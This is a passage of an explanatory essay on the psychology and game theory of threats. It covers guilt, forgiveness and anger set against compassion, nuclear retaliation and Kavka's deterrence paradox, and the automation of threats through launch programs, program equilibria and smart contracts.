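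Battigalli and Dufwenberg define a second kind of guilt, guilt from blame, for people who mind only how much others think those people meant to let them down. Suppose Cleo has 2 dollars, which Ann and Bob can each try to steal. If both steal, they get a dollar each. Ann and Bob both have a guilt weight between 1 and 2. With ordinary guilt, neither steals if the other doesn't, because the guilt would outweigh the 2 dollars gained. With guilt from blame, at least one of them can steal comfortably, because Cleo sees only that her money is gone and doesn't know whom to blame.

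A threatener would feel less of this second kind of guilt if she punished as one of a group, since the target couldn't tell who was responsible. This guilt would also do less to keep her from backing down if her allies could never find out.

Someone might also feel guilty for breaking her word even if nobody was relying on it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula leaves this out, but other economists treat guilt as a fixed penalty for breaking a social norm. A threatener who thinks people should do what they say would then punish whenever she would give up more than 3 dollars to avoid the penalty. This could be one reason people at Virginia Tech punished more often when they had sent threats.

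The target's guilt can make a threat unnecessary. If the threatener expects 13 dollars and he grabs, he lets her down by 10. He shares if his guilt weight is above 1, because his guilt then outweighs the 10 dollars he would gain by grabbing. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove more generally that, in games without chance, players with high enough guilt weights can settle on any outcome if every alternative would leave somebody with less money. But a weight above 1 means that he minds her disappointment more than an equal loss of his own, which is a lot to expect of a stranger. She must also expect him to share, because if she expects him to grab, he doesn't let her down and can take the money without guilt.

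### When the relationship is worth more than revenge

We often threaten people we need. McCullough and colleagues propose a forgiveness system that restrains revenge when it would do the avenger too much harm. The offender or his friends might retaliate, or the avenger might lose the relationship, and it takes time to find a new friend or ally and learn to trust them.

In their theory, the choice between revenge and forgiveness depends on the estimated risk that the offender will do it again, which favours revenge, and the estimated future value of the relationship, which favours forgiveness. Suppose the two players will meet in the deterrence game once more, and punishing a grab now would make the target share next time. The threatener gives up 3 dollars now to gain 10 later, so revenge earns her 7. If punishing him would also end a friendship worth more than 7 dollars to her, she does better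 to forgive. If she is already convinced that he won't grab again, revenge gains her nothing, so she does better to forgive even if he is only a slight acquaintance.

McCullough and colleagues say that a forgiving victim lets the offender know that he harmed her and that good relations are still possible if he stops. Someone who puts up with a loss only because she is too weak to hit back hasn't forgiven in this sense. Forgiveness is an attempt to make the offender care more about the victim, whereas revenge makes him more wary of harming her.

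The theory has some support. In a 2010 study, McCullough and others followed people for 100 days after someone had hurt them. Those who saw more value in the relationship forgave faster, even after allowing for how close they felt to the offender, how painful the offence was and whether the offender had apologised. But the study relied on participants' own reports, and people may notice what they like about someone because they are already forgiving him. Studies of animals avoid this problem. Chimpanzees, wolves and several other species make friendly contact after a fight, most often with partners who are useful to them.

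Apologies work mainly by changing the first estimate. According to McCullough and colleagues, good apologies express sympathy for the victim and a clear intention not to repeat the offence. Admitting fault without remorse or an attempt to make amends can make victims less forgiving, perhaps because it confirms that the harm was deliberate. Apologies are easy to fake, so offenders do better if they back them with a sacrifice, such as paying compensation. In some societies, enemies hand over their weapons when they make peace.

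Guilt in the offender may prompt such apologies. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, studied this with a game in which one player promises to return money that the other invests with him. Afterwards the players rated their emotions. The experimenters then announced a surprise second game, and the players who had handled the money could send a message before it began. The emotion ratings helped predict who would apologise and who would trust the same partner again. The study measured trust rather than punishment, but someone willing to invest with the same partner again has presumably given up on revenge.

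In a commentary on the theory, Aureli and Schaffner argue that people and other animals can forgive without estimating what a relationship will be worth, because their feelings about a partner already sum up how past dealings with him have gone. Someone guided by such feelings might spare an old friend who is about to move abroad for good, even though a calculation of future benefits would give her no reason to.

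### What a target can foresee

Compassion, guilt and forgiveness can reduce the harm done after a threat fails, but they can also make threats more likely to fail, because targets may know about them in advance. A money-minded target in the deterrence game shares only if he puts the chance of punishment above 59 per cent. Suppose 70 per cent of threateners are angry enough to punish, and targets know this. Every target shares, and nobody is punished. Now suppose one in five of these angry threateners would relent out of pity, and targets know this too. The chance of punishment falls to 56 per cent, so every target grabs, and 56 games in 100 end with both players getting nothing.

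A little mercy can therefore lead to more punishment, though much more mercy reduces it again. If nine in ten of the angry threateners relented, only 7 games in 100 would end in punishment, but the threateners would lose 10 dollars in each of the other 93. Real targets differ in what they know and how much risk they will take, so the change would be more gradual than in this example, but in the same direction.

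Guilt can lead a threatener to spare a target because he expected her to. According to the table, a threatener with a θ of 0.03 and a guilt weight of 0.2 would punish a target who thought punishment as likely as not, but spare one who was sure she would not punish him, because punishing him would let him down twice as much. A target who disbelieves her threat is therefore safer as long as she knows he disbelieves it, so he has a reason to tell her that he knows she would never do it.

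The target of a threat has a reason to look as pitiful as he can. The tears that softened the students in the hot-sauce experiment were fake. If displays of suffering and remorse were always this easy to fake, threateners would learn to ignore them, just as targets would learn to ignore anger that was easy to fake. McCullough and colleagues point to blushing as a sign of remorse that is hard to produce at will, and people judge those who blush after an offence to be more trustworthy.

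It is less clear whether targets count on mercy in practice. In the Virginia Tech experiment, targets who could receive messages expected more punishment than the threateners planned. But they faced a new, anonymous partner in every round, so they could not learn who was soft-hearted. Friends and relatives know each other better and have more to lose from a quarrel. A child who has heard the same threat many times without seeing it carried out has good evidence that his mother won't carry it out this time either.

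## Anger against restraint in threats of mass killing

Cooling, compassion and guilt all work against anger, and a single inequality can show how they combine. It is only an illustration built on the earlier model, and the numbers are invented. A threatener punishes if

A × H > c + G × H

H is the harm the punishment does to the target, c is what it costs the threatener, A is her current anger, and G is her compassion and guilt. A and G are rates. If A is 0.5, she would pay 50 cents to take a dollar from the target, and if G is 0.2, each dollar he loses hurts her as much as losing 20 cents herself. In the frustration model, A is θ multiplied by her frustration. If θ is 0.1 and she had been sure the target would share, her frustration starts at 10 and A starts at 1. Treating guilt as a fixed rate is a simplification because it leaves out what the target expected.

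In the deterrence game, the harm H is 17 and the cost c is 3. Suppose her anger A starts at 1 and halves every ten minutes. With no compassion or guilt, she is willing to punish until A falls to 3/17, or about 0.18, after 25 minutes. If G is 0.2, the threat lapses after 14 minutes, when A reaches about 0.38. The table shows what happens if the punishment does more harm but still costs her 3 dollars.

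| Harm to the target | Threat lapses if G = 0 | Threat lapses if G = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | after 25 minutes | after 14 minutes |
| 170 | after 58 minutes | after 22 minutes |
| 1,700 | after 91 minutes | after 23 minutes |
| 17 million | after 224 minutes | after 23 minutes |

Dividing the inequality by H gives A > c/H + G. As H grows, c/H shrinks towards zero and the condition approaches A > G. A threatener with no compassion or guilt stays willing to punish for another ten minutes each time the harm doubles. One with a G of 0.2 gives up after about 23 minutes at most, however much harm she could do. Compassion and guilt shorten the time she stays willing to punish by 11 minutes when the harm is 17 dollars, and by more than three hours when it is 17 million.

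The halving time matters a great deal, and real anger may not fade so regularly. The delay experiments suggest that some grievances hardly weaken in a day. If A never fell below G, a threat to do enormous harm would never lapse.

### Does compassion keep pace with the number of victims?

The inequality assumes that the millionth victim arouses as much compassion as the first. The American psychologist Paul Slovic has long argued otherwise. He uses the term psychic numbing for the tendency of each additional death to move us less, until large numbers hardly move us at all. In a 2007 experiment he ran with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

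Other psychologists question how reliable the effect is, or whether it comes from an inability to feel for large numbers. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment with about a thousand people and found no difference between responses to the girl and to the statistics. Cameron and Payne reported in 2011 that people felt less compassion for a group of suffering children than for one child only if they expected to be asked for money. They concluded that people suppress feelings that might require sacrifices. If they are right, a leader who is inclined to retaliate may be especially unlikely to feel for the victims, because compassion would interfere with retaliating.

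These experiments were about helping people, and refusing to kill them may be different. But suppose compassion grows only with the square root of the harm, and c is already too small to matter. A hundred times as many victims would then arouse ten times as much compassion, so G, measured per victim, would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the threat would last 56 minutes instead of 23.

Anger may also become numb. Someone who wants revenge may be no more satisfied by a million deaths than by a thousand. If the wish to punish also grew with the square root of the harm, A would fall as much as G, and the threat would last no longer than before. Numbing therefore makes mass killing more likely only if it weakens compassion more than it weakens anger.

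Numbing can also affect the target. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) warned that even certain knowledge of the damage might not have enough emotional impact to change a decision about war, because a massive nuclear attack is so hard to comprehend and feel. A government that can't imagine losing thirty cities may not fear it much more than losing three.

### Revenge after a nuclear attack

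A second strike is a nuclear attack that a country launches after suffering one. Governments threaten second strikes to deter first ones, but carrying out the threat can't bring back the dead. The philosopher Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out the moral argument that retaliation would do great harm for no useful purpose, because deterrence would already have failed. No moral person who understood this could be willing to retaliate. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, argues that retaliating would not even serve a country's own interests. If so, an enemy who expects the victim to be rational has no reason to fear a second strike.

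The political scientists McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, argue that the threat of retaliation is believable because people want revenge. Like McCullough and colleagues, they think this desire evolved as a deterrent, although the avenger simply expects to enjoy striking back. Because everybody recognises the desire in other people, an attacker expects retaliation even from a country that has nothing left to gain by it.

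Much of this is Frank's theory of anger applied to states. McDermott and colleagues add a distinction between retaliation from anger and retaliation from hatred. Angry people punish in proportion to the offence and are satisfied if the offender understands what he did wrong, so the two sides can still make peace. People who hate want the enemy to suffer or disappear, whether or not he understands why. McDermott and colleagues think a limited war provokes anger and a devastating surprise attack provokes hatred. This changes the earlier calculation, because hatred presumably cools much more slowly than a burst of anger, so a threat that depends on hatred could outlast any delay.

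They draw their evidence from other people's research. Chimpanzees and bonobos both retaliate, which suggests that the tendency is at least five million years old. Brain scans show activity in reward areas when people consider retaliating. Halperin and others studied the Arab-Israeli conflict and found that people they had made angry became more willing to compromise, while people they had made feel hatred became less willing.

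The evidence that people want revenge is stronger than the evidence that leaders would launch a second strike. Brain scans of people punishing someone in a game can't show what a president would do after losing most of his country. McDermott and colleagues write that few people doubt such retaliation would happen, but they offer no survey of leaders or military officers to support this. They accept that revenge often disappoints people, but their argument depends only on people expecting it to be pleasurable.

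The Virginia Tech results give reason to expect both revenge and restraint. Threateners punished more often when it cost them less, so revenge should be most likely from someone who has already lost nearly everything and has little more to lose by punishing. But even when punishing cost only one dollar, about a third of threateners did not punish the grab, and they had no innocent victims to consider.

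Some government practices make sense if leaders rely on revenge. McDermott and colleagues mention that some countries station a few military advisers on allied territory. The advisers can't stop an invasion, but their deaths would enrage the country that sent them, which makes its promise to fight more believable. The Soviet Union, however, built a system called Dead Hand to make retaliation more automatic, which suggests that its planners didn't trust revenge to be enough. McDermott and colleagues regard such measures as psychologically redundant.

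A leader also can't easily get the same effect by pretending to be enraged. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he could not be restrained when he was angry and had his hand on "the nuclear button". He expected Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, to beg for peace within two days. McDermott and colleagues note that the plan doesn't seem to have worked.

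Hatred, unlike anger, can also leave its target with no reason to hold back, because the target would suffer whatever he did, as in the deterrence game. Between states, this matters if the hatred is older than the attack, since a government that thinks its enemy wants to exterminate it whatever it does has a reason to strike first. McDermott and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that a leader's fixed image of the other side as an enemy can be enough to break the link between revenge and deterrence. Anger that only an attack can provoke would be safer, but it also fades.

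### Whom the anger is aimed at

In the deterrence game, the person who grabs is the one who suffers, but a nuclear strike kills mostly people who had no part in the decision to attack. This was the philosopher David Lewis's main charge against nuclear revenge in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He wrote that American vengeance on the Soviet Union would fall mainly on people who obeyed their rulers out of fear, and he described them as the enemy's victims.

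Suppose a leader wants to hurt only those he blames, but feels compassion for everyone. If he blames one victim in ten, his anger applies to a tenth of the harm and his compassion to all of it. If G is 0.2 and c is negligible, he retaliates only if A is above 2, so a leader who starts at A = 1 wouldn't retaliate even in the first minute. The larger the share of victims he doesn't blame, the less his anger helps to enforce the threat.

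McDermott and colleagues think that avengers rarely limit revenge to the people who wronged them. They cite research on "social substitution", in which people hold every member of a group responsible for what one member did. People do this more readily if the group seems united. An enemy population that visibly disagrees with its government may therefore be safer from revenge, and a leader who wants to retaliate has a reason to describe the whole country as guilty.

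Lewis thought vengefulness was inseparable from loyalty, and he did not despise it. He doubted that a man could really love his country without being disposed to harm its enemies. If he was right, a country can't easily recruit officers who are devoted to their fellow citizens but indifferent to revenge. But he held that no loyalty could excuse a massacre that killed mostly the wrong people.

### Intending what one ought not to do

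Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asked what a leader who has the compassion to hold back, and knows it, should do if a threat is the only way to prevent a catastrophe. He imagined a country that can deter a nuclear attack only if it truly intends to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. Retaliating would be clearly wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. But the intention to retaliate would very probably prevent the attack, and then nobody would die.

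Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most moral philosophers had assumed the opposite. We condemn a man who plans a murder even if his victim dies of a heart attack first. Kavka replied that an intention formed to deter is unusual because it has effects of its own, even if it is never carried out. A murderer intends to kill because he wants his victim dead, but a defender forms the intention to retaliate in order to prevent an attack, and may have no desire to retaliate.

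His second conclusion is that a rational and moral person can't form this intention. She knows that if the attack came she would have overwhelming reasons not to retaliate (in the inequality, G would exceed A), and resolving to do it anyway doesn't change those reasons. Kavka described the good person as a captive "in the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful person who wants to punish the attackers at any cost to others can form the intention.

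She would have to make herself worse to escape. Kavka suggested that she might do this through something like a re-education programme, which would change her values until she was willing to retaliate. His third conclusion is that this could be her duty. Conversely, a leader who is already vengeful might be wrong to become a better person, because the improvement would remove the intention that prevents the war.

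One objection is that a leader would find bluffing easier than corrupting herself, and more likely to work. Kavka answered that she could try to change her character and bluff if she failed. He argued that when the possible disaster is large enough, even a slight improvement in deterrence would justify the attempt. His answer depends on the assumption that forming the intention carries only a small risk of having to act on it. It also leaves out what else a deliberately hardened leader might do, such as escalate a minor crisis.

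David Gauthier went further than Kavka in a 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, arguing that if it is rational to form the intention, it is also rational to carry it out. In the deterrence game, a sincere intention to punish leaves the threatener better off on average if it makes the target share more than about 23 per cent of the time, the same threshold that a rare vengeful type has to pass. On Gauthier's view, a threatener whose target still doesn't share should punish, because punishing was part of the plan that gave her the best prospects.

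Lewis objected that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, which we should judge separately. The first can be right and the second wrong, and sadly the right act might cause the wrong one. His objection seems sound to anyone who thinks that a reason for doing something must lie in what the act will achieve. Gauthier rejected that assumption, so the dispute is about what a reason is. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, partly sided with Gauthier, arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

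Gauthier later reconsidered some of his earlier work. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) discusses a farmer whose crops are ready a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help him if he sincerely promises to help in return, but the farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by keeping his word. Gauthier argued that the farmer should keep it, because making a sincere promise and honouring it is, as a whole, the best course he can choose. According to the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, the 1994 theory supports keeping such assurances but no longer supports carrying out threats that have failed.

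There is good reason to treat assurances and threats differently. Keeping an assurance completes an exchange that benefits the person who gave it, whereas carrying out a failed threat only adds to the threatener's loss. After returning the neighbour's help, the farmer is still better off than if he had harvested alone. A threatener who punishes a grab ends up with nothing, but would have had 3 dollars had she never made the threat. If this is right, reason alone can't enforce a threat of retaliation, so enforcement must come from anger, hatred or some outside device.

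### What a commander could know

Kavka's paradox and Gauthier's answer both assume that retaliation would be useless and that the person in charge would know it. Lewis thought the second assumption absurd. After a nuclear attack, the president would know that there had been many explosions, and roughly where some of them were. He wouldn't know how much of the country would survive the fallout, disease and economic collapse, or whether the enemy had more missiles to fire. A counterattack might destroy those missiles or end the war, but it might also provoke another attack. The president would therefore face a terrible gamble rather than a plain choice between useless vengeance and mercy.

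Lewis concluded that leaders should intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it seems right at the time. Such an intention involves no wickedness, and he thought it would provide deterrence "galore". Even a counterattack aimed only at unfired missiles would cause dreadful damage, and the enemy couldn't be sure that an angry president would keep to the limits he had set when calm.

Deterrence may need much less certainty than the deterrence game suggests, where the target shares only if he thinks punishment is more than 59 per cent likely. Suppose an attacker would lose a hundred times as much from retaliation as he hoped to gain from attacking. If he decides by the average outcome, a chance of retaliation of just over 1 per cent is enough to stop him. This assumes that he considers the odds carefully and feels the size of the loss, and a leader who is numb to large numbers or expects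 to be attacked anyway might do neither.

Lewis's argument is strongest for a president with working communications soon after an attack. It is weaker for a submarine captain who has heard nothing from home for a month and might be nearly certain that no country is left to save. He would also have had a month to calm down, or to think about the people he had lost.

### One life for the codes

Most proposals for making deterrence work try to remove obstacles to retaliation, but in 1981 the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher suggested adding one. A young officer follows the American president with a case containing the codes needed to fire nuclear weapons. Fisher proposed putting the codes inside a volunteer's chest instead. As Boing Boing (2015) recounts, the president would have to cut them out before he could start a nuclear war, using a heavy butcher knife that the volunteer carried. *Roger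 Fisher on Proxy Murder*, by siawyoung, reproduces the passage from Fisher's article in which the president says, "George, I'm sorry but tens of millions must die."

Fisher thought the language of war planning distanced a president from the deaths he would cause. He imagined a president in a staff meeting approving "SIOP Plan One", named after the American plan for nuclear war, as an abstract question. Under Fisher's proposal, the president would first have to kill George, a volunteer with the launch codes implanted near his heart, which would show him what an innocent death is.

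Fisher's proposal would make no difference to a president who counted every death equally. George would be one more victim among tens of millions, and if the president's anger outweighed his compassion for all the others, one more death would be unlikely to stop him. The proposal works only if something like numbing is real, so that one man with a name and a face can stop a president when the deaths of millions could not. George has also done nothing to provoke the president, whereas an enemy's face might remind him of what he was avenging.

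Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and that "He might never push the button." Fisher could reply that the jargon already distorts it. Research on hot and cold states doesn't settle whether a president who feels the deaths would judge better than one who doesn't, because people in either state misjudge what they would want in the other.

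The stronger part of the objection is that the enemy would also know about the knife, and might attack if he concluded that no president could use it. But the knife would also hinder a president who wanted to strike first or who was about to respond to a false alarm, and hesitation in those cases would not weaken deterrence. If the threat of retaliation is as frightening as Lewis supposed, it could still deter even if the president were considerably less likely to carry it out.

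The loss of credibility would probably be greater for threats made on behalf of other countries. A president asked to avenge an ally's capital has less anger to overcome his reluctance, and McDermott and colleagues point out that such promises are hard to believe for that reason. Having to kill George first might make them even harder to believe.

No president has faced such a test. Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice* notes that nothing obliges an American president to consider the moral weight of a missile before launching it. Kavka mentioned that a defender can avoid relying on his own willingness to act by handing the decision to someone known to be eager for revenge or to a machine that retaliates automatically. The machine would not have to kill Fisher's volunteer, and it would have no anger to lose.

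## Replacing passion with a program

Algorithmic precommitment means having a program carry out a threat when a stated condition holds, without a further human choice. The Soviet Dead Hand came close to this. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how, once someone had activated it, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leaders and, if there was none, transferred the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. That official still had to decide whether to launch, and might have hesitated.

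A program has a simpler job in the deterrence game, where it destroys all the money if the target grabs and does nothing if he shares. A target who knows this will share, just as he would if he knew the threatener was vengeful. The program and the vengeful person begin to differ when time passes, somebody lies or something goes wrong.

### Anger and code as enforcers

| Question | Angry person | Program |
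|---|---|---|
| Does it fade? | Often, unless the person keeps going over the grievance | No, but its owner may be able to switch it off |
| Can someone fake it? | Yes, at the risk of being found out | Yes, by claiming to have one |
| Can the target inspect it? | Only through the person's face, words and reputation | Yes, if the owner reveals the code and shows that it is in control |
| Can pleading stop it? | Sometimes | Only by moving an owner who can cancel it |
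| Does it allow for mistakes? | Often, because an accident gives little reason for anger | Only if someone wrote a check for that mistake |

If a punishment is due a month after the grab, an angry threatener has a month to cool down, but a program will carry it out on the day. If its owner can switch the program off, though, the threat again depends on how she feels while she can still do so. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that people have to design an automated launch system, activate it and perhaps decline to override it. Political leaders may not want to give up that much control.

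A calm threatener can easily claim to have such a program. She gains as much from this bluff as from pretending to be furious, and she doesn't have to fake a facial expression. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that states are very unlikely to show rivals the source code of a launch system, because the rivals might find a weakness in it. If automation makes threats more effective, states also have a reason to lie about having it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a public announcement would make the claim more believable, since a leader caught lying would lose credibility. The threat would then depend partly on the leader's reputation, which is an older commitment device.

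Publishing a program's code may not be enough to convince the target. The target also has to know that this program controls the money or the missiles, and that nobody has kept a way to stop it. Finally, the target has to understand the program. Dead Hand followed fixed rules, but a system that learns from examples can be hard to understand even for the people who built it. A threatener who wants to be believed should therefore choose the simplest program that can carry out the threat.

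Automating a threat protects it from the threatener's pity but exposes it to sabotage. Tears and apologies have no effect on a program unless its code allows for them, so a target who also can't persuade the owner to relent might try to hack the system. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could start a war between their enemies or prevent a country from retaliating.

The greatest danger is that a program will act on a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack that wasn't happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and didn't report it to his superiors as an attack. A program set to retaliate whenever the system reported an attack would have launched missiles. Human checks can fail too, because people tend to trust computers too much, and another officer might have believed the warning. Programs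 also leave little time to correct a mistake, and the destruction of a city can't be reversed. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the stock market in minutes, though the market recovered.

### What certainty is worth

A money-minded target shares once he puts the chance of punishment above 59 per cent. If he already puts it at 70 per cent because he knows the threatener's temper, a program that raises it to 100 per cent won't change what he does. The added certainty is only a safety margin, which matters if some targets underestimate the danger or want the money unusually badly.

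The cost of that margin comes from the program triggering by mistake after the target has shared, which destroys the whole 20 dollars each time. No saving elsewhere offsets this loss. The players have 20 dollars between them whether the target shares or the threatener accepts a grab, so deterrence only moves 10 dollars from one player to the other.

The threatener, however, can gain from a very unreliable program. If it triggers by mistake in a fraction *e* of the games in which the target shares, she averages 13 × (1 − *e*) dollars. A threatener who would otherwise accept every grab gets 3 dollars, so she gains from the program unless *e* is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Even if the program destroyed everything in half the games, she would average 6.50 dollars, more than double the 3, while the target would average 3.50 instead of 17. She therefore has a reason to install a program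 that nobody concerned with both players would allow.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence by making sharing less safe. Sharing then earns the target 7 × (1 − *e*) dollars on average. If one game in five goes wrong, he shares only if he puts the chance of punishment for a grab above 67 per cent. Every threat includes a promise not to punish a target who complies, and that promise has to be credible too.

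*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a promise of this kind between states, and how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful future AI to threaten their survival. A penalty for breaking the promise might look trivial once the United States had gained enough power, and its leaders or their aims might change. A threatener's wish to punish can fade for similar reasons. One remedy Patell and Guest consider is an action that would make the promise very difficult or impossible to break later. In the deterrence game, a program that could destroy the money only after a confirmed grab would serve this purpose.

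### Programs that read each other

Both sides can use programs, and each program can take the other's code into account. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium for this situation in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea. Each player submits a program, which receives the other's program as input and chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing only their own program.

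Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma earn 3 dollars each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other player nothing. Without programs, each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, both earn 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program cheats, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the threat to cheat keeps both cooperating without anyone being angry. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program to earlier work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

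This program is fragile. If one player adds a harmless comment to the code, the texts no longer match and both programs cheat. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues described a more robust program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cheats if it finds none. Nobody can exploit it as long as the proof system never proves anything false. Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of it will both find a proof and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will.

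A program could also run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each may wait for the other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) deals with this by assuming either that every program finishes or that one that doesn't counts as having chosen a default action, such as cheating. When the program controls a threat, someone has to choose that default carefully, because if the default is to punish, a technical fault will trigger the punishment just as a grab would.

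Letting programs read each other's code doesn't settle which side gets its way. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if an ordinary game has an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, programs that always play those actions are in equilibrium too. The deterrence game has two such equilibria, one with sharing and one with an accepted grab, so both remain equilibria when programs play it.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. In their computer experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information led to more cooperation. With no information, the players are back in the ordinary game, so a program can't deter a target who knows nothing about it, any more than a temper he has never seen could.

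### A threat in a smart contract

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Anyone can read the program, and nobody can change it unless its code allows it. It can hold money and release or destroy it according to its rules. This removes a weakness that Schelling found in the house buyer's bet, where the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet.

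Suppose the threatener puts 4 dollars into a smart contract. If the target grabs and she doesn't punish him, the contract sends the money to an address from which nobody can withdraw it. Otherwise it returns the money to her. As with the 4-dollar forfeit to a third party described earlier, she is then 1 dollar better off punishing a grab than accepting it.

The target can't pay anyone to cancel the forfeit, but he can pay her to put up with it. If he offers her 2 of his 17 dollars not to punish him, she accepts because she ends up with 1 dollar instead of 0. He keeps 15 dollars, whereas sharing would have left him with 7. With a forfeit of *F* dollars, he has to pay her at least *F* − 3, so he keeps 20 − *F* or less. The bribe is therefore unprofitable only if the forfeit is above 13 dollars. If he shares, she gets the whole deposit back, so a larger deposit costs her little except the use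 of the money in the meantime.

A stronger version puts the 20 dollars themselves in the contract, which destroys them as soon as the target grabs. The threatener then has no decision to make, and there is nothing left to bargain over. But the contract responds only to information on the ledger. If the offence happens elsewhere, such as a late delivery or a broken fence, somebody has to report it through a data service called an oracle. The target can then try to bribe whoever runs the oracle, which brings back the problem with Schelling's third party.

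Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, uses a threat like this to protect its records. People who help run it put down deposits, and the software destroys part of a deposit if the owner's computer signs two contradictory messages. Some operators have lost money because a backup machine started by accident and signed as well. The rule makes no exception for accidents, though a human judge might have let them off.

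### Do automated nuclear threats seem more credible?

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three experiments on this question, published the following year in *Delegating Destruction*. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version people control the launch, and in the other Russian AI systems launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

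Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a measure of the threat's credibility, and said whether they would support crossing it. In the two public samples, each person read one randomly assigned version. The Members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were too few to split into groups.

| Sample | Effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use | Effect of automation on willingness to cross the line |
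|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9 per cent |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | 39.1 per cent against 38.5, not significant | About 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing it |

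In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They left this statement out of the other two experiments because a real system might include an override. This may explain why the effect on willingness to cross the line was weaker in the second experiment.

The results for MPs are puzzling, since automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with one. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

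Stating the nuclear threat explicitly raised the MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. They first read a version in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons, and put the chance at 34.3 per cent. After reading an explicit threat, automated or not, they put it at about 39 per cent.

The estimate for the automated threat was also strikingly low. The scenario told the MPs that the system was on and would launch automatically, so anyone who took it literally should have given a figure close to 100 per cent. They may have doubted the system or expected someone to intervene. Outside an experiment, no narrator would tell the target that the system existed, so the effect would probably be smaller.

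In the first experiment, people also thought Russia was over 13 percentage points more likely to use nuclear weapons by accident if the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could make a target back down. But the question was about accidents that happen even if NATO doesn't cross the line. Giving in doesn't protect against those, so the fear should make giving in less attractive, as mistakes do in the deterrence game.

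Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects they found "meaningful but modest" and recommend against automated launch systems. The US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to make them, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Russia had made no such pledge when Schwartz and Horowitz published their study.

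### Without anger and without compassion

The same question arises in ordinary warfare. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armed robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, partly because they wouldn't kill from anger or revenge. He has cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which about one soldier or marine in ten admitted unnecessarily mistreating civilians or damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were more likely to have mistreated civilians. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the laws of war.

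Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, took the opposite view in its report *Losing Humanity* (2012). It accepted that robots would feel no anger, but argued that they would also lack the compassion that stops soldiers from killing civilians. It added that a dictator whose troops might refuse to fire on a crowd could rely on robots to obey.

Both sides agree that a machine would feel neither anger nor compassion, but they disagree about which feeling matters more in war. The previous section's inequality, which sets anger against compassion, helps show when each side is right. At a checkpoint where a soldier has just lost a friend, anger is the main danger, and a rule that someone wrote calmly could well save lives. Compassion may be the main thing preventing mass killing, because the person giving the order loses little compared with the harm it does. Human Rights Watch's argument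 is therefore stronger for threats of mass killing, which governments have most reason to automate.

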